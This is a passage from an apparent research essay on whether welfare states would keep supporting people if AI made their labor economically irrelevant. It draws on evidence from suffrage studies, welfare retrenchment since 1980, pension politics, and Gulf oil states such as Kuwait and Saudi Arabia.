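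The vote was therefore not a fully independent cause of social provision, because it resulted partly from the threat that preemption theory emphasizes. It could still have had its own effects after the threat had passed, but the evidence for this is mixed, as Aidt and Jensen acknowledge. In *Political Participation and the Welfare State*, a review of this research, Borck (2018) reports that Toke Aidt, Jayasri Dutta and Elena Loukoianova found that wider voting rights increased government spending in 12 western European countries between 1830 and 1938, mainly on security and infrastructure. This finding fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the vote guarantees future transfers.

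In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue that leaders liberalize when they have more to fear from the masses and concentrate power when they have more to fear from insiders. If AI left the masses unable to threaten leaders, leaders would worry mainly about insiders and, by this argument, concentrate power.

To separate the effect of votes from the effect of fear of unrest, researchers have looked for people who gained the vote for reasons that had little to do with their ability to cause unrest.

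### Women's suffrage and public health

American states gave women the vote at different times from 1869 onward, and the Nineteenth Amendment required the remaining states to do the same in 1920. Miller (2008), in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, used these differences in timing to compare what happened in each state when its law changed. Legislators almost immediately changed how they voted, and local public health spending jumped, paying for large door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 deaths a year. Drawing on this and earlier research, Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018) put the increase at 36 percent for health spending and 24 percent for social spending.

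In *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History*, an earlier draft of the study, Miller (2006) tested whether states that gave women the vote were already turning to public health. He found no unusual change in child mortality just before the laws passed, and the effect of suffrage was no different in states that had it forced on them. Only deaths from infectious diseases such as diphtheria and diarrhea responded, and better hygiene helps to prevent some of these diseases.

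Most of these women couldn't have stopped the economy by striking, and nobody expected them to start a revolution, so the study is good evidence that votes matter. But the women also had temperance groups, women's clubs and mothers' associations, which were campaigning for child welfare before most American women could vote. This is encouraging for the looser version of labor-power theory, because these organizations didn't depend on members meeting at work or paying dues out of wages.

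Not all the gains lasted. In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which provided more than a million dollars a year for the health of mothers and infants. Nobody yet knew how women would vote, and a historian quoted by Miller says the act passed mainly because politicians feared punishment at the polls. Congress let the program lapse in 1929, when it was clear that women did not vote as a bloc. Morgan-Collins (2018) also notes that some of the early success of women's suffrage was later reversed. Voting rights evidently affect spending partly through how politicians expect people to vote, and those expectations can change while the rights stay the same.

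Other studies of women's suffrage disagree about its effect on budgets. Borck reports that Miller found no increase in total spending, while John Lott and Lawrence Kenny found that U.S. state spending immediately rose by 14 percent. In Norway, turnout rose after women got the vote in local elections, but researchers found no effect on school or poor relief spending. Borck considers the difference between Norway and the United States unexplained. Norwegian women may have been less organized around these issues, or may have wanted much the same spending as men.

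### Voting machines in Brazil

Brazil's introduction of electronic voting comes closest to a change in only votes. Adults of every class already had the right to vote, but the paper ballots were hard to use. Voters had to write down a candidate's name or number, and in 1998 voters in São Paulo chose among 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. Nearly a quarter of Brazilian adults couldn't read or write a simple note. Roughly a quarter of all votes cast on paper were blank or spoiled. The new machines showed a picture of the chosen candidate and warned voters who typed an invalid number.

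Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, measured the effect of voting machines using a shortage in 1998, when only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters received them. Municipalities just above that cutoff were otherwise very similar to those just below it, but about 90 percent of their votes counted, compared with 78 percent. The gap was about 15 percentage points where illiteracy was high and 9 points where it was low. Turnout was the same above and below the cutoff, so the machines mainly helped people who were already coming to the polls. There was no gap in 1994, when everyone voted on paper, or in 2002, when everyone used a machine.

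State governments were responsible for much of public health care, which mattered most to poorer Brazilians because richer ones often used private care. To see whether the extra votes changed policy, Fujiwara compared states where the machines arrived at different times. For example, in a state where 80 percent of voters lived in large municipalities, most voters would have switched to machines in 1998, while in a state where only 20 percent did, most would have switched in 2002. If the new votes increased health spending, it should have grown faster in the first state after 1998 and in the second after 2002.

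The data show this pattern, and few other causes would have favored one group of states for four years and then the other. A complete switch to machines raised the share of state budgets that went to health by 3.4 percentage points over about eight years, an increase of roughly a third. Among mothers who hadn't finished primary school, the share with at least seven prenatal visits rose by 7 points, though this estimate is imprecise. The share of their babies with a low birth weight fell by half a percentage point. Fujiwara found no similar effects for mothers with more schooling.

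The study is the best evidence here that votes have an effect of their own, because the voting machines didn't bring these voters into unions or make them more useful to employers. Total state spending did not detectably rise, however, and the extra money for health came from other parts of the budget, mostly administration and planning. Fujiwara points out that Brazilian states had little power to tax progressively or pay cash benefits, and that the method would miss a slow increase in the size of government.

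In both Brazil and Miller's study, votes shifted money within budgets more clearly than they enlarged budgets. Such shifts can help a poor minority a great deal, but they would do much less for a whole population without wages. Wages and benefits still make up about half of national income in the United States, and reallocating existing budgets could not replace them. The evidence that votes enlarge government as a whole comes mostly from comparisons of countries, where other causes are hardest to rule out.

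Making it easier to vote doesn't always help the poor. Swiss cantons introduced voting by mail at different times, and Roland Hodler and colleagues found that turnout rose while welfare spending fell. They think the new voters were less informed and so more open to campaigns funded by interest groups. The result is fragile because it is statistically significant only when the model allows each canton its own curved trend over time. In Sweden, by contrast, moving local elections to the same day as national ones in 1970 raised turnout, especially among people with low incomes, and local spending went up.

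### Whether inequality leads to redistribution

Meltzer and Richard's model makes a second claim, which matters more for AI because displaced workers in democracies already have the vote. It predicts that redistribution rises when the median voter's income falls relative to the mean. Inequality in general isn't enough. Acemoglu and colleagues show this with two imaginary societies, each with three equal groups:

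| | Incomes of the three groups | Mean | Median | What the median voter wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 2, 3 and 7 | 4 | 3 | Some redistribution |
| Society B | 0, 4 and 8 | 4 | 4 | None |

Society B is more unequal, but its median voter earns exactly the mean and has nothing to gain from a tax.

Most tests have not supported the claim. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* (1998) adapted the model to American states and followed them from 1979 to 1991. It found little evidence, with any of its statistical methods, that state governments redistributed more as inequality grew. The effect may be hard to find among states because a state that taxes the rich heavily risks losing them to its neighbors.

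*Testing Theories of Redistribution* (Huber, Machtei and Stephens 2023) tests the median-voter model against labor-power theory, using 504 yearly observations of rich democracies between 1969 and 2019. It measures redistribution as the percentage by which taxes and transfers reduce the Gini score of working-age households.

When unemployment rises, more people have no wage and more collect benefits, so both inequality and redistribution increase even if policy hasn't changed. To separate this effect from the effect of policy, they also measured how generous the rules were and accounted for unemployment and single parenthood.

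A higher ratio of mean to median income, which means the median household is further behind, was strongly associated with less redistribution. Meltzer and Richard predicted the opposite. Left-wing governments were associated with more redistribution and much more generous benefits. Labor-power theory, which Huber and colleagues favor and John Stephens helped to create, predicts both results. It holds that the rich turn economic inequality into political influence unless people with lower incomes are well organized.

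This doesn't prove that a wider gap reduces redistribution. Strong unions both hold wages closer together and push for better benefits, so countries that have them would combine a small gap with a lot of redistribution even if neither caused the other. Another result fits voting theory better. The political scientists Noam Lupu and Jonas Pontusson argue that the middle class sides with the poor when its income is closer to theirs than to the incomes of the rich. Huber and colleagues found that this kind of inequality was associated with more generous benefits, though not with more redistribution overall. AI that replaced office workers would move middle-class incomes closer to those of the poor.

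Median household income in these countries was always far above a tenth of the mean, so the results provide little evidence about full automation. They are more relevant to its early stages and suggest that voters won't automatically get more redistribution as they fall behind.

### Votes of people whose work was still needed

In nearly all of these studies, employers and the state needed the new voters or their families. The Brazilians who gained from voting machines did much of the country's manual work. American women fed and clothed the workforce, raised the next generation of workers, and took over many men's jobs during the First World War. President Woodrow Wilson asked the Senate in 1918 to pass women's suffrage as a war measure. Arnsbarger (2023) uses two House votes to study whether women's war work affected support for suffrage. Even spending on infant health made financial sense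 for the state, which would later tax those infants' wages.

Votes and economic usefulness may multiply each other's effects. In that case, if the need for people's work fell to a tenth of its present level, a gain in voting power would add only a tenth as much provision as it does now. A study of voters whose work was in demand would find that votes matter whether or not the effects multiply, so it couldn't show what would happen if the demand disappeared.

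Two studies of the American South that Borck reviews come closer to separating the causes. Suresh Naidu compared neighboring counties across state borders in the nineteenth century, where only one of the two states had introduced poll taxes or literacy tests. Turnout fell in the states with these rules, and Black schools there, but not white schools, ended up with fewer teachers per pupil. The planters' continued need for Black workers did not prevent this.

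Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington studied what happened after the Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished literacy tests. Turnout and state funding both rose more in counties with large Black populations than in similar counties of states that had never used the tests. By then machines were taking over the last of the cotton picking, so Black Southerners were gaining public money just as the landowners who had employed many of them needed their labor less. Voting theory predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain if public spending depends on how useful people's labor is.

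The case is still an imperfect test because many Black Southerners had other jobs by 1965, a powerful civil rights movement supported them, and riots in American cities had frightened politicians. A better test would compare how much money new voting rights brought to counties where machines had already replaced most farm workers with how much they brought to counties where people still picked cotton by hand. If the amounts were similar, that would be evidence that votes still bring in money when employers no longer need the voters' labor.

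## Social spending since unions began to shrink

Since about 1980, workers in most rich countries have lost much of their organized power but kept their jobs, wages and votes. If unions and left parties won the welfare state, as labor-power theory holds, it should have shrunk as the unions did, and forty years is long enough for even a slow decline to show. Whether it did depends a good deal on the measure. Governments spend a larger share of national income on social programs than in 1980, but many replace less of a sick or unemployed worker's lost wages.

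### Fewer members, larger budgets

The share of employees in OECD countries who belonged to a union fell from 30 percent in 1985 to 19 percent in 2005 and 15 percent in 2023/24, according to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*. Collective agreements covered 47 percent of employees in 1985 and cover 33.6 percent now. Coverage fell more slowly than membership because industry-wide agreements in much of Europe also apply to nonmembers. Employers stayed organized, and firms in employers' associations still employ about 55 percent of private-sector workers, compared with about 59 percent in the 1980s.

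Public social spending grew by about a third as a share of GDP while union membership halved. The average for OECD countries rose from about 16 percent of GDP in 1980 to 22 percent in the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, according to the OECD. The latest figure is 21.2 percent, according to Wikipedia's *List of countries by social welfare spending*, which draws on the OECD's database. The union and spending averages aren't quite comparable, because only the union average gives large countries more weight, but the opposite trends are clear.

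Most of the increase in social spending went to pensions and health care. Between 1980 and 2005, total spending grew by 4.6 percentage points of GDP, including 1.9 points for old age and 1.6 for health. Unemployment benefits took about 1 percent of GDP in both the early 1980s and 2005, though they cost more during slumps.

Social spending doesn't consistently follow union strength in individual countries. In Iceland, 90 percent of employees are union members and public social spending is 19.2 percent of GDP, while France has few union members and spends 30.6 percent. Union membership in South Korea has been fairly stable, but spending rose from about 7 percent of GDP in 2005 to 15.3 percent. British and New Zealand governments weakened industry-wide bargaining in the 1980s and 1990s, and far fewer workers now have a collective agreement. Britain still spends 23.0 percent and New Zealand 24.6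 percent, both above the average. Sweden, where over 60 percent of employees are still union members, has cut its spending from about 29 percent of GDP in 2005 to 26.1 percent.

Two details in the union figures help explain why social provision might outlast union membership. Unions remain much stronger in the public sector, where 41.3 percent of employees belong to one, compared with 10.1 percent in the private sector. Teachers and nurses depend on public budgets for their jobs, so the surviving unions have a strong interest in defending social programs. The OECD also finds that membership is near or above 50 percent only in Norway and in countries where union-linked bodies administer unemployment benefits, such as Denmark and Sweden. Where such bodies exist, unions and the welfare state help sustain each other. This arrangement might even suit people without jobs, but private insurance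 funds that don't require union membership have been weakening it.

### Why cuts are hard to make

Pierson (1996), in *The New Politics of the Welfare State*, gave the best-known explanation of why social programs survived the decline of the movements that built them. He argued that cutting a welfare state differs from expanding one because politicians can claim credit for creating a pension but mostly try to avoid blame when they reduce one.

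The blame is hard to avoid because the losses fall on a few people and the gains are spread thinly. If a government takes $1,000 a year from each of 2 million claimants and 40 million taxpayers share the savings, each taxpayer gains $50 a year. The claimants will notice and may well organize, but few taxpayers will change their vote over $50. Pierson adds that people react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. American voters, for example, are more likely to turn out or desert their usual party because they dislike a candidate than because they like one.

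Large programs also create groups that defend them. By the late 1980s, nearly half of the electorate in many countries received a benefit or a salary from the welfare state. The American Association of Retired Persons had 28 million members and a staff of 1,300, more than a hundred of whom worked on legislation. Pierson concluded that groups like this may make the welfare state less dependent on the unions and parties that first expanded it. He also thought wage bargaining systems were more fragile than welfare states because fewer people have a stake in them.

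Pierson tested the argument on Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden. Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan were the hardest cases for any theory of union power, since both wanted deep cuts and fought unions. In Pierson's view, neither achieved much of what they had planned for social programs. He still thought cuts were possible, but expected governments to make them hard to see, to set one group of claimants against another, and to bring opposition parties into the decision to share the blame.

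### What spending totals hide

Pierson relied largely on spending figures, and critics replied that spending can rise while every claimant gets less. A small invented example shows how:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people per 1,000 workers | 40 | 80 |
| Benefit as a share of the usual wage | 80% | 60% |
| Total cost, in average wages | 32 | 48 |

If the number of unemployed claimants doubles and the government cuts each person's benefit by a quarter, total spending on the benefit still rises by 50 percent. Total spending would fall only if the government cut the benefit by more than half.

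*Welfare-State Retrenchment Revisited* (Clayton and Pontusson 1998) reports that Swedish governments lowered unemployment benefits from 90 to 75 percent of the wage in the first half of the 1990s. This would have looked like a minor change in the 1980s, when hardly anyone was unemployed, but it mattered much more in the early 1990s because unemployment had shot up. Clayton and Pontusson think researchers should judge provision against need, and need was growing. Among men working full time in Britain and the United States, the gap between high and low earners widened by more than a third from 1979 to 1995, so even an unchanged welfare state would have left those countries less equal.

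Allan and Scruggs, in *Political Partisanship and Welfare State Reform in Advanced Industrial Societies* (2004), measured benefits directly. For 18 countries in each year from 1975 to 1999, they calculated the replacement rate, meaning the benefit as a percentage of the wage it replaces. They took the benefit an average production worker would receive for the first six months without work, subtracted taxes, and divided the result by the worker's take-home pay. They then averaged the rates for a single person and a married worker with two children. The official rate can be very misleading. Danish law in 1999 promised the unemployed 90 percent of their wages, but after taxes and a cap on payments, a single worker on the average production wage got 62.3 percent.

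The table shows their unemployment figures for seven countries with very different unions:

| | Unions since 1985 | Replacement rate in 1975 | Highest rate, 1975–99 | Rate in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Steep fall in bargaining coverage | 62.5% | 62.5% | 32% |
| New Zealand | Steep fall in bargaining coverage | 48% | 56.5% | 42.5% |
| Sweden | Still over 60% of employees | 79% | 86.5% | 72.5% |
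| Belgium | Membership held up | 74% | 74% | 62% |
| Canada | Membership fairly stable | 67.5% | 69% | 65.5% |
| Norway | Membership fairly stable | 54% | 71% | 70% |
| France | Few members | 46.5% | 76% | 71% |

In 11 of the 18 countries, the rate in 1999 was at least five points below its peak, and in 10 it was lower than in 1975. Sick pay changed in much the same way. These substantial cuts did not show up in spending totals. But benefits in eight countries were still more generous than in 1975, including France, where few workers belong to unions. Belgium cut unemployment benefits by 12 points even though its unions kept their members. Rates across the 18 countries moved closer together, as the more generous countries tended to cut more.

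In the United States under Reagan, the replacement rate for unemployment benefits fell from 65 to 59 percent after the government made the benefits taxable. Claimants still got the same check but later owed income tax on it. This supports both Pierson's argument that politicians would make cuts hard to see and Allan and Scruggs's argument that such cuts were real.

### Whether parties still mattered

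If claimants had replaced unions and left parties as the welfare state's defenders, which parties govern should matter less. Korpi and Palme (2003), in *New Politics and Class Politics in the Context of Austerity and Globalization*, tested this with data on the benefits that citizens could legally claim in 18 countries between 1975 and 1995. They found that after long growth, these rights had declined, with significant cuts in several countries. Which parties governed still made a difference to cuts after Korpi and Palme accounted for economic conditions, globalization and the number of institutions that could block a law.

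Allan and Scruggs give the sizes of the effects. They related each year's change in the replacement rate to the parties in the cabinet the year before, allowing for economic growth, budget deficits, unemployment, trade and lasting differences between countries. They also let the effects change after each country's recession around the early 1980s. The figures below are the estimated effects of a cabinet made up entirely of left or right parties, in percentage points a year:

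| Cabinet | Unemployment benefit, before the recession | Unemployment benefit, after | Sick pay, before | Sick pay, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All left | +2.95 | +0.84 (not significant) | +2.82 | +0.73 (not significant) |
| All right | +0.19 (not significant) | −1.51 | +1.39 (not significant) | −2.09 |

Left parties raised benefits while welfare states were growing, and right parties cut them afterward. This would explain why some earlier studies concluded that parties had stopped mattering. They looked for an effect of left governments after 1980, but the important difference was whether the right was in power.

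The annual effects don't simply add up, because high rates tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. In the model for right-wing cabinets after the recession, a rate that starts 10 points higher falls by about 1.8 points more over the next year. With this tendency included, unemployment benefits would be about 4.6 points lower after four years of purely right-wing government than after four years with no right-wing parties in cabinet. A claimant would notice that loss, but it would not come close to dismantling the program.

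Britain fits the party explanation less well than it first appears to. Its replacement rate for the unemployed fell from 62.5 percent in 1975 to 48 percent in 1980, so nearly half of the fall to 32 percent came before Thatcher could have had much effect. Labour governed for most of those five years, and British union membership was close to its all-time high. Thatcher did then cut sharply, and between 1980 and 1989 the British rate fell by 18 points while the average for the 18 countries rose by one.

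The evidence for labor-power theory is also less direct than the evidence about parties. Allan and Scruggs tested how much unions, employers and governments negotiate policy together, but not union membership itself. Countries with more of this negotiation seemed to cut less, but the result disappeared in some versions of the model. Parties of the right also came to power because people voted for them, so a voting theorist can accept every number in the table and argue that the electorate had moved to the right. Labor-power theorists would have to show that weaker unions helped the right to win before they could claim the result as support.

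Korpi (2003), in *Welfare State Regress in Western Europe*, counts full employment as part of the postwar welfare state, because European governments had promised it to workers along with pensions and sick pay. By that definition, the return of mass unemployment in the mid-1970s was a major loss, even where benefits stayed the same. Pierson saw budget pressure as coming from outside government, but Korpi blames much of it on the unemployment that governments had allowed.

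Korpi has a point about Europe, since a worker who wanted a job and got a benefit had clearly lost something. But his definition prejudges the question when applied to AI, because it would count labor irrelevance as the largest welfare cut in history even if everyone received a generous income. It seems better to measure jobs and benefits separately and ask whether one can survive without the other.

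### A long plateau

The decline looks milder in later data than in the critics' work from the early 2000s. Kenworthy (2024), in *The Good Society*, compares three measures of benefit generosity in rich democracies. One covers pensions since 1930, another covers programs from childhood to old age since 1960, and the third combines benefit levels with rules on who qualifies and for how long. All three rise until the mid-1980s and then flatten, with increases in some countries and cuts in others. Pension spending kept growing mainly because there were more old people. The typical pension has replaced about the same share of a wage since around 1980.

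One might expect a plateau if labor had lost the strength to win more but others could still defend what it had won. Slower economic growth after the early 1970s could also explain it, as could the fact that some benefits had little room left to rise. Norway's sick pay, for example, replaced 100 percent of the wage in both 1985 and 1999.

The critics have largely won the argument over measurement. *Fifty years of welfare state generosity* (Scruggs and Ramalho Tafoya 2022) describes a dataset on unemployment, sickness and pension benefits that now covers 21 countries. Evelyne Huber and John Stephens, whose earlier work found that party differences narrowed sharply in the 1980s, have since adopted an index built from those data as their measure of generosity. Pierson also turned to data on generosity, covering about three decades, in *Welfare State Reform Over the Very Long Run*. Huber and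 colleagues' study of the years up to 2019 still linked left governments with more generous benefits.

Electing left parties hasn't always protected voters' benefits, however, because those parties have made cuts too. *How do social democrats legitimize cutbacks* (2025) follows a social democratic party that defended budget cuts after the crisis of the 1990s, reductions in sickness insurance in the early 2000s and further cuts to social security between 2015 and 2019. The party presented them as a way to save the welfare state.

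Dherbécourt and Didier (2025), in *The share of GDP devoted to social protection expenditure rises again*, report that spending on social benefits in France grew by 4.8 percent in 2024, and that social protection's share of GDP rose both there and across Europe. For the reasons Allan and Scruggs gave, we can't tell from these totals whether any individual French claimant is better off.

### Losing a union and losing a job

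The record since 1980 is strong evidence against a quick collapse. Union membership halved, but social provision suffered far less than it would have if it depended on membership alone. The strict version of labor-power theory allows for a slower decline, and some of the signs it predicts did appear. Benefits for working-age people suffered while pensions held up, and people entering the system got worse terms than those already in it. Allan and Scruggs found that governments had made it harder to qualify for unemployment benefits. Clayton and Pontusson found that, from about the mid-1980s, a growing share of people had no access to the main insurance programs and had to rely on means-tested assistance.

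But workers in these decades lost only one source of leverage. Employers still needed them, and even people without a union could quit for a better job. Governments still drew much of their revenue from wages. If leverage and votes multiply each other's effects, provision could still collapse if workers lost the rest of their leverage. Forty years of weaker unions can't rule that out, because labor's leverage never came close to zero.

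The programs that did best are also a poor guide to what displaced workers would get. Rich countries protected pensions, which nearly everyone expects to draw one day, and were much more willing to cut support for the unemployed, who were usually a small minority. But AI could make the unemployed a majority, which pensioners have never been. By Pierson's reasoning, each new claimant would also have a reason to defend the benefits.

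The other half of Pierson's reasoning would work against the people who receive benefits. Cuts have been unpopular partly because the savings are spread over so many taxpayers that nobody fights for them. If AI moved most income to the owners of machines, the owners would pay most of the tax. The earlier cut saved 2 billion dollars a year, or 50 dollars for each of 40 million taxpayers. If 20,000 owners had been paying for the program instead, each would save 100,000 dollars a year and have a strong reason to organize too.

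## People who are supported without working

Pensioners, Qatari citizens and Alaskans all receive public money that depends little on whether an employer wants them. By contrast, the Gulf economies would stop without migrant workers, who receive little except wages. These groups are a closer match for labor irrelevance than workers who lost their unions but kept their jobs, though something else may explain how each group is treated.

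### Pensioners and their one issue

Pensions are the largest part of social spending in rich countries. They averaged 7.8 percent of GDP, out of about 20 percent for all social programs (OECD 2020). A broader measure that includes services such as long-term care came to 9.4 percent of GDP in 2023, about a fifth of all government spending, according to the OECD's *Old-age pensions*.

Aging explains only part of this. In the United States, federal spending on the old grew from 1.3 percent of GDP in 1950 to 9.1 percent in 1996, a factor of 7, while their share of the population grew by a factor of 1.6. By 1996, all levels of government together spent more than $21,000 on each person aged 65 or over and less than $4,000 on each person under 25. In *Social Security, Retirement, and the Single-Mindedness of the Electorate*, Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin (2003) attribute the extra growth to the political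 power of the old and ask how people who had stopped working gained so much of it.

Their answer is that retired people have less to distract them. In the model, half the population is young and half is old, and everyone belongs to one of two occupations, say law and medicine. During an election campaign, each person makes one argument. Working lawyers argue that lawyers work too hard and doctors should do more, while working doctors argue the opposite, so the two largely cancel out. Retired lawyers have no job to argue about, so they argue that old people deserve a rest, and retired doctors agree with them. The sympathy that voters end up feeling for the old is

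$$B_{old} = b\,(l_o - l_y)$$

where $l_o$ and $l_y$ are the shares of old and young people who aren't working, and $b$ measures how much campaign arguments change people's minds. Politicians who want votes then give the old money and discourage them from working. More of them retire, which makes them more single-minded still.

This would explain why public pensions often penalize wages more than investment income. In 1995, three quarters of the countries with data had rules that pushed old people to stop working, but 89 percent largely ignored income from investments. A Spanish pensioner who earned any wage lost the pension. A program meant only to relieve poverty would be unlikely to treat a low-wage worker more harshly than a wealthy investor.

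Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin had no reason to consider AI, but their formula implies that it could erode the advantage of the old. If 80 percent of the old and 10 percent of the young don't work, the old have an advantage of $0.7b$. If automation raises joblessness among the young to 40 percent, the advantage falls to $0.4b$. If nobody works, it disappears, because everyone else is then as single-minded as pensioners. The model can't predict what either group would get in that case, since it doesn't include owners of machines whom they could tax.

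The evidence for the model is rather thin. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin rely partly on Fortune magazine's survey of Washington insiders, who ranked the main lobby for older Americans first three times and second once. They also argue that occupations with long hours have powerful lobbies, but to make the clergy fit they have to count the Christian Coalition as a lobby for clergymen. A bigger problem is that the model implies the unemployed should be powerful too, yet governments have been much more willing to cut unemployment benefits than pensions. Most unemployed people expect to find a job soon, though, while pensioners expect to remain pensioners. People permanently displaced by AI would resemble pensioners in that respect.

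Displaced workers might still lack a program to defend. The political scientist Andrea Campbell, whose work the paper cites, found that Social Security helped create the focused voters who now protect it. Displaced workers may therefore need to win a decent benefit before they become good at defending one.

### Whether pensioners are a special case

Pensioners may do well because they paid for their pensions, or at least because taxpayers believe they did, but contributions clearly aren't essential. The OECD explains that when governments expanded pensions in the 1960s and 1970s, retirees got benefits worth more than their contributions, and governments also helped people with low incomes who hadn't had time to build up pension rights. New Zealand pays a public pension to older people who have lived there long enough, whether or not they ever had a job.

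Pensions also spare workers the cost of supporting their retired parents, so a worker may vote for pensions to protect the family budget. If labor became fully irrelevant, few families would have an earner, and this reason to support pensions would largely disappear. It is hard to say how far overall support would fall, because childless voters pay for pensions too.

Finally, workers hope to grow old, so those who pay for pensions have a personal stake in them. Recent reforms offer a rough test of how much this matters. If workers' own expectations protected pensions, workers should defend their future benefits as strongly as pensioners defend current ones. Governments have instead put many of the cuts on people who are still working. Denmark will raise its retirement age from 69 to 70 in 2040, Belgium is raising its from 65 to 67 by 2030, and Czechia will credit each year of work with slightly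 less pension. Some measures also affect current pensioners. Slovakia is freezing an annual bonus, and Austria and Belgium have limited increases for people with large pensions. Still, the pattern suggests that people already drawing a pension are better protected than those who expect one later.

That is mildly encouraging for people who might live on transfers after full automation, because they would be claimants from the start. But unlike the workers who pay for pensions now, the owners of the machines would not expect to need the money themselves.

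### Oil states that look after their citizens

Writers who expect AI to make governments neglect people, such as Drago and Laine, often point to states that depend on oil revenue. Health data don't support the general claim that these states neglect their people. In recent UN estimates, fewer than 10 of every 1,000 children die before age five in Qatar, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Wealthy democracies do somewhat better, with a figure of about 2 in Norway. But Oman and Saudi Arabia were among the five countries that improved most on the UN's human development index between 1970 and 2010, and neither had an elected parliament with power over the government.

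Poorer oil producers have done much worse. Around 70 of every 1,000 children die before age five in Angola and Equatorial Guinea, and about 100 in Nigeria. The main reason in Nigeria may be that it produces little oil per person. It has recently pumped about 1.4 million barrels a day for some 230 million people, or roughly 2 barrels a year each. Kuwait has pumped about 2.4 million barrels a day for 1.5 million citizens, or some 580 barrels a year each. At $70 a barrel, that is about $150 a year per Nigerian and $41,000 per Kuwaiti citizen.

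A government with large revenues and a small population can afford to be generous, but evidently it isn't always. Equatorial Guinea has fewer than 2 million people, and around 2008 its income per person was higher than Poland's. President Teodoro Obiang, who took power in a coup in 1979, spent little of the money on health or schools.

*The Wages of Oil*, by the political scientist Michael Herb, describes how the Gulf states of Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates support their citizens. They provide free health care, free education through university, marriage grants and housing help, but they distribute cash mostly through government jobs. About 90 percent of economically active citizens in these countries worked in the public sector, and the number of new posts depended on how many citizens had graduated rather than on how much work there was. A Kuwaiti researcher whom Herb quotes calls the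 bureaucracy a "respectable, and apparently modern means of distributing part of the 'loot'". Some Kuwaitis reported for their first day and found no desk. Qataris who lost a state job kept their salary until they found another.

Distributing oil income through state jobs leaves some people out, even when the jobs involve no work. Between 1999 and 2006, about 98,000 Kuwaitis applied for state jobs and 78,000 got one. In the years with detailed figures, nearly all of those who didn't get one were women with a high school education or less.

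The Gulf states are the best evidence so far against the employers' version of industrial-need theory. For decades, their governments have spent heavily on the health and schooling of people whom private employers mostly don't want and whose wages the state doesn't tax. Rulers did at first want educated citizens to replace foreign officials, as industrial-need theorists can point out, but that motive can't explain thousands of posts with nothing to do.

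The simple formula that multiplies useful work by votes fails here too. It predicts that citizens of the Emirates would receive almost nothing, because they have little economic leverage and no parliament that can remove a minister. Rulers may be buying loyalty, as preemption theory holds. Foreigners heavily outnumber citizens, and the rulers need citizens to staff the army and police. Gulf ruling families also came to power long before oil was discovered, with the help of merchants and tribes who could have backed a rival relative. Depending on that support may have given the families habits of sharing that Obiang never needed to acquire.

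### Kuwait with and without a parliament

Kuwait and the Emirates gave their citizens much the same package of free services and state jobs, although Kuwaiti citizens could vote and Emirati citizens mostly couldn't. Kuwait has had an elected National Assembly for most of the time since 1963, and its members could question ministers and block laws, while the Emirates have only an advisory council. Whether oil money reached ordinary people therefore doesn't seem to have depended on the vote.

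Kuwait was far ahead of the other Gulf monarchies in political freedom and behind all of them in moving beyond oil. Herb attributes much of this to the labor market. In most countries, voters care about private business because it employs them and pays for public services. Private firms in the Gulf hire mainly foreigners and have paid little tax, so Kuwaiti voters had little to gain from their growth and preferred members of parliament who defended state salaries. In the Emirates, rulers didn't need voters' approval, so they could build Dubai into a business center. Voters without jobs in an automated economy might be as indifferent to business as Kuwaiti voters were, unless taxes on it paid for their benefits.

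In May 2024 the emir, Mishal al-Ahmad Al-Sabah, suspended the Assembly for up to four years. *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait*, from the Arab Center Washington DC, describes the deadlock before the suspension, with ten elections in 18 years and delays to a refinery and a debt law. Emirs had closed the Assembly twice before, from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992.

Benefits have largely survived so far. Salaries and subsidies make up 76 percent of the 26.1 billion dinars that Kuwait plans to spend in 2026–27, according to Arab News' *Kuwait forecasts 54.7% rise in fiscal deficit as oil revenues weaken*. They come to about 13,000 dinars, or $43,000, per citizen, though some of the money pays foreign employees. The same budget raised social support by 16 percent, as The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait allocates 3.9 bln dinars for subsidies in 2026-27 fiscal year* reports. But the budget assumes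 an oil price of $57 a barrel and would need $90.50 to balance. In February, deficits were already leading the government to consider new taxes and changes in education and health care, according to The New Arab's *Kuwait mulls new taxes to lower its growing budget deficit* (2026).

The government has also reduced the number of citizens. In a single round in June 2026, it revoked the citizenship of more than 2,000 people (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown*, 2026). In August it approved amendments that take political rights away from naturalized citizens and widen the grounds for revocation (The National, *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights*, 2026). Stockwood puts the total number of people stripped of citizenship in the thousands, including children (*Revised nationality legislation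 violates basic human rights requirements*, Gulf Centre for Human Rights, 2026).

The revocations may not be meant to save money, but a Kuwaiti who loses citizenship can also lose the claim to a state job and housing help, without any cut in benefits. Researchers who track only benefit levels would miss that loss. The Assembly might not have prevented the revocations, since many Kuwaitis resent naturalized citizens, but its members could at least have questioned a minister about them in public. Two and a half years without a parliament is also too short to conclude that Kuwaitis didn't need one to keep their benefits.

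### Saudi Arabia in 2011

Saudi Arabia's response to the Arab uprisings is a clear recent case of a government spending money to prevent unrest. In February and March 2011, after crowds had forced out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion of extra spending, roughly a quarter of the previous year's GDP. The money was to be spent over several years on measures including 500,000 homes, an unemployment benefit, and higher minimum pay for state employees.

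The plan also included 60,000 new jobs in the Interior Ministry, which runs the police. On March 11, the day activists had chosen for protests, officers filled the streets of Riyadh and almost nobody came. Three days later Saudi troops entered Bahrain to help its monarchy. The king evidently saw transfers and repression as compatible, and some of the money served both purposes, since it gave young men a salary and the state more police.

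Fear of revolt doesn't explain everything Gulf rulers gave away that year. Qatar had no significant protests, yet it raised the pay of citizens in state jobs by 60 percent in September. Its rulers may have been very cautious, or they may have had plenty of revenue from natural gas.

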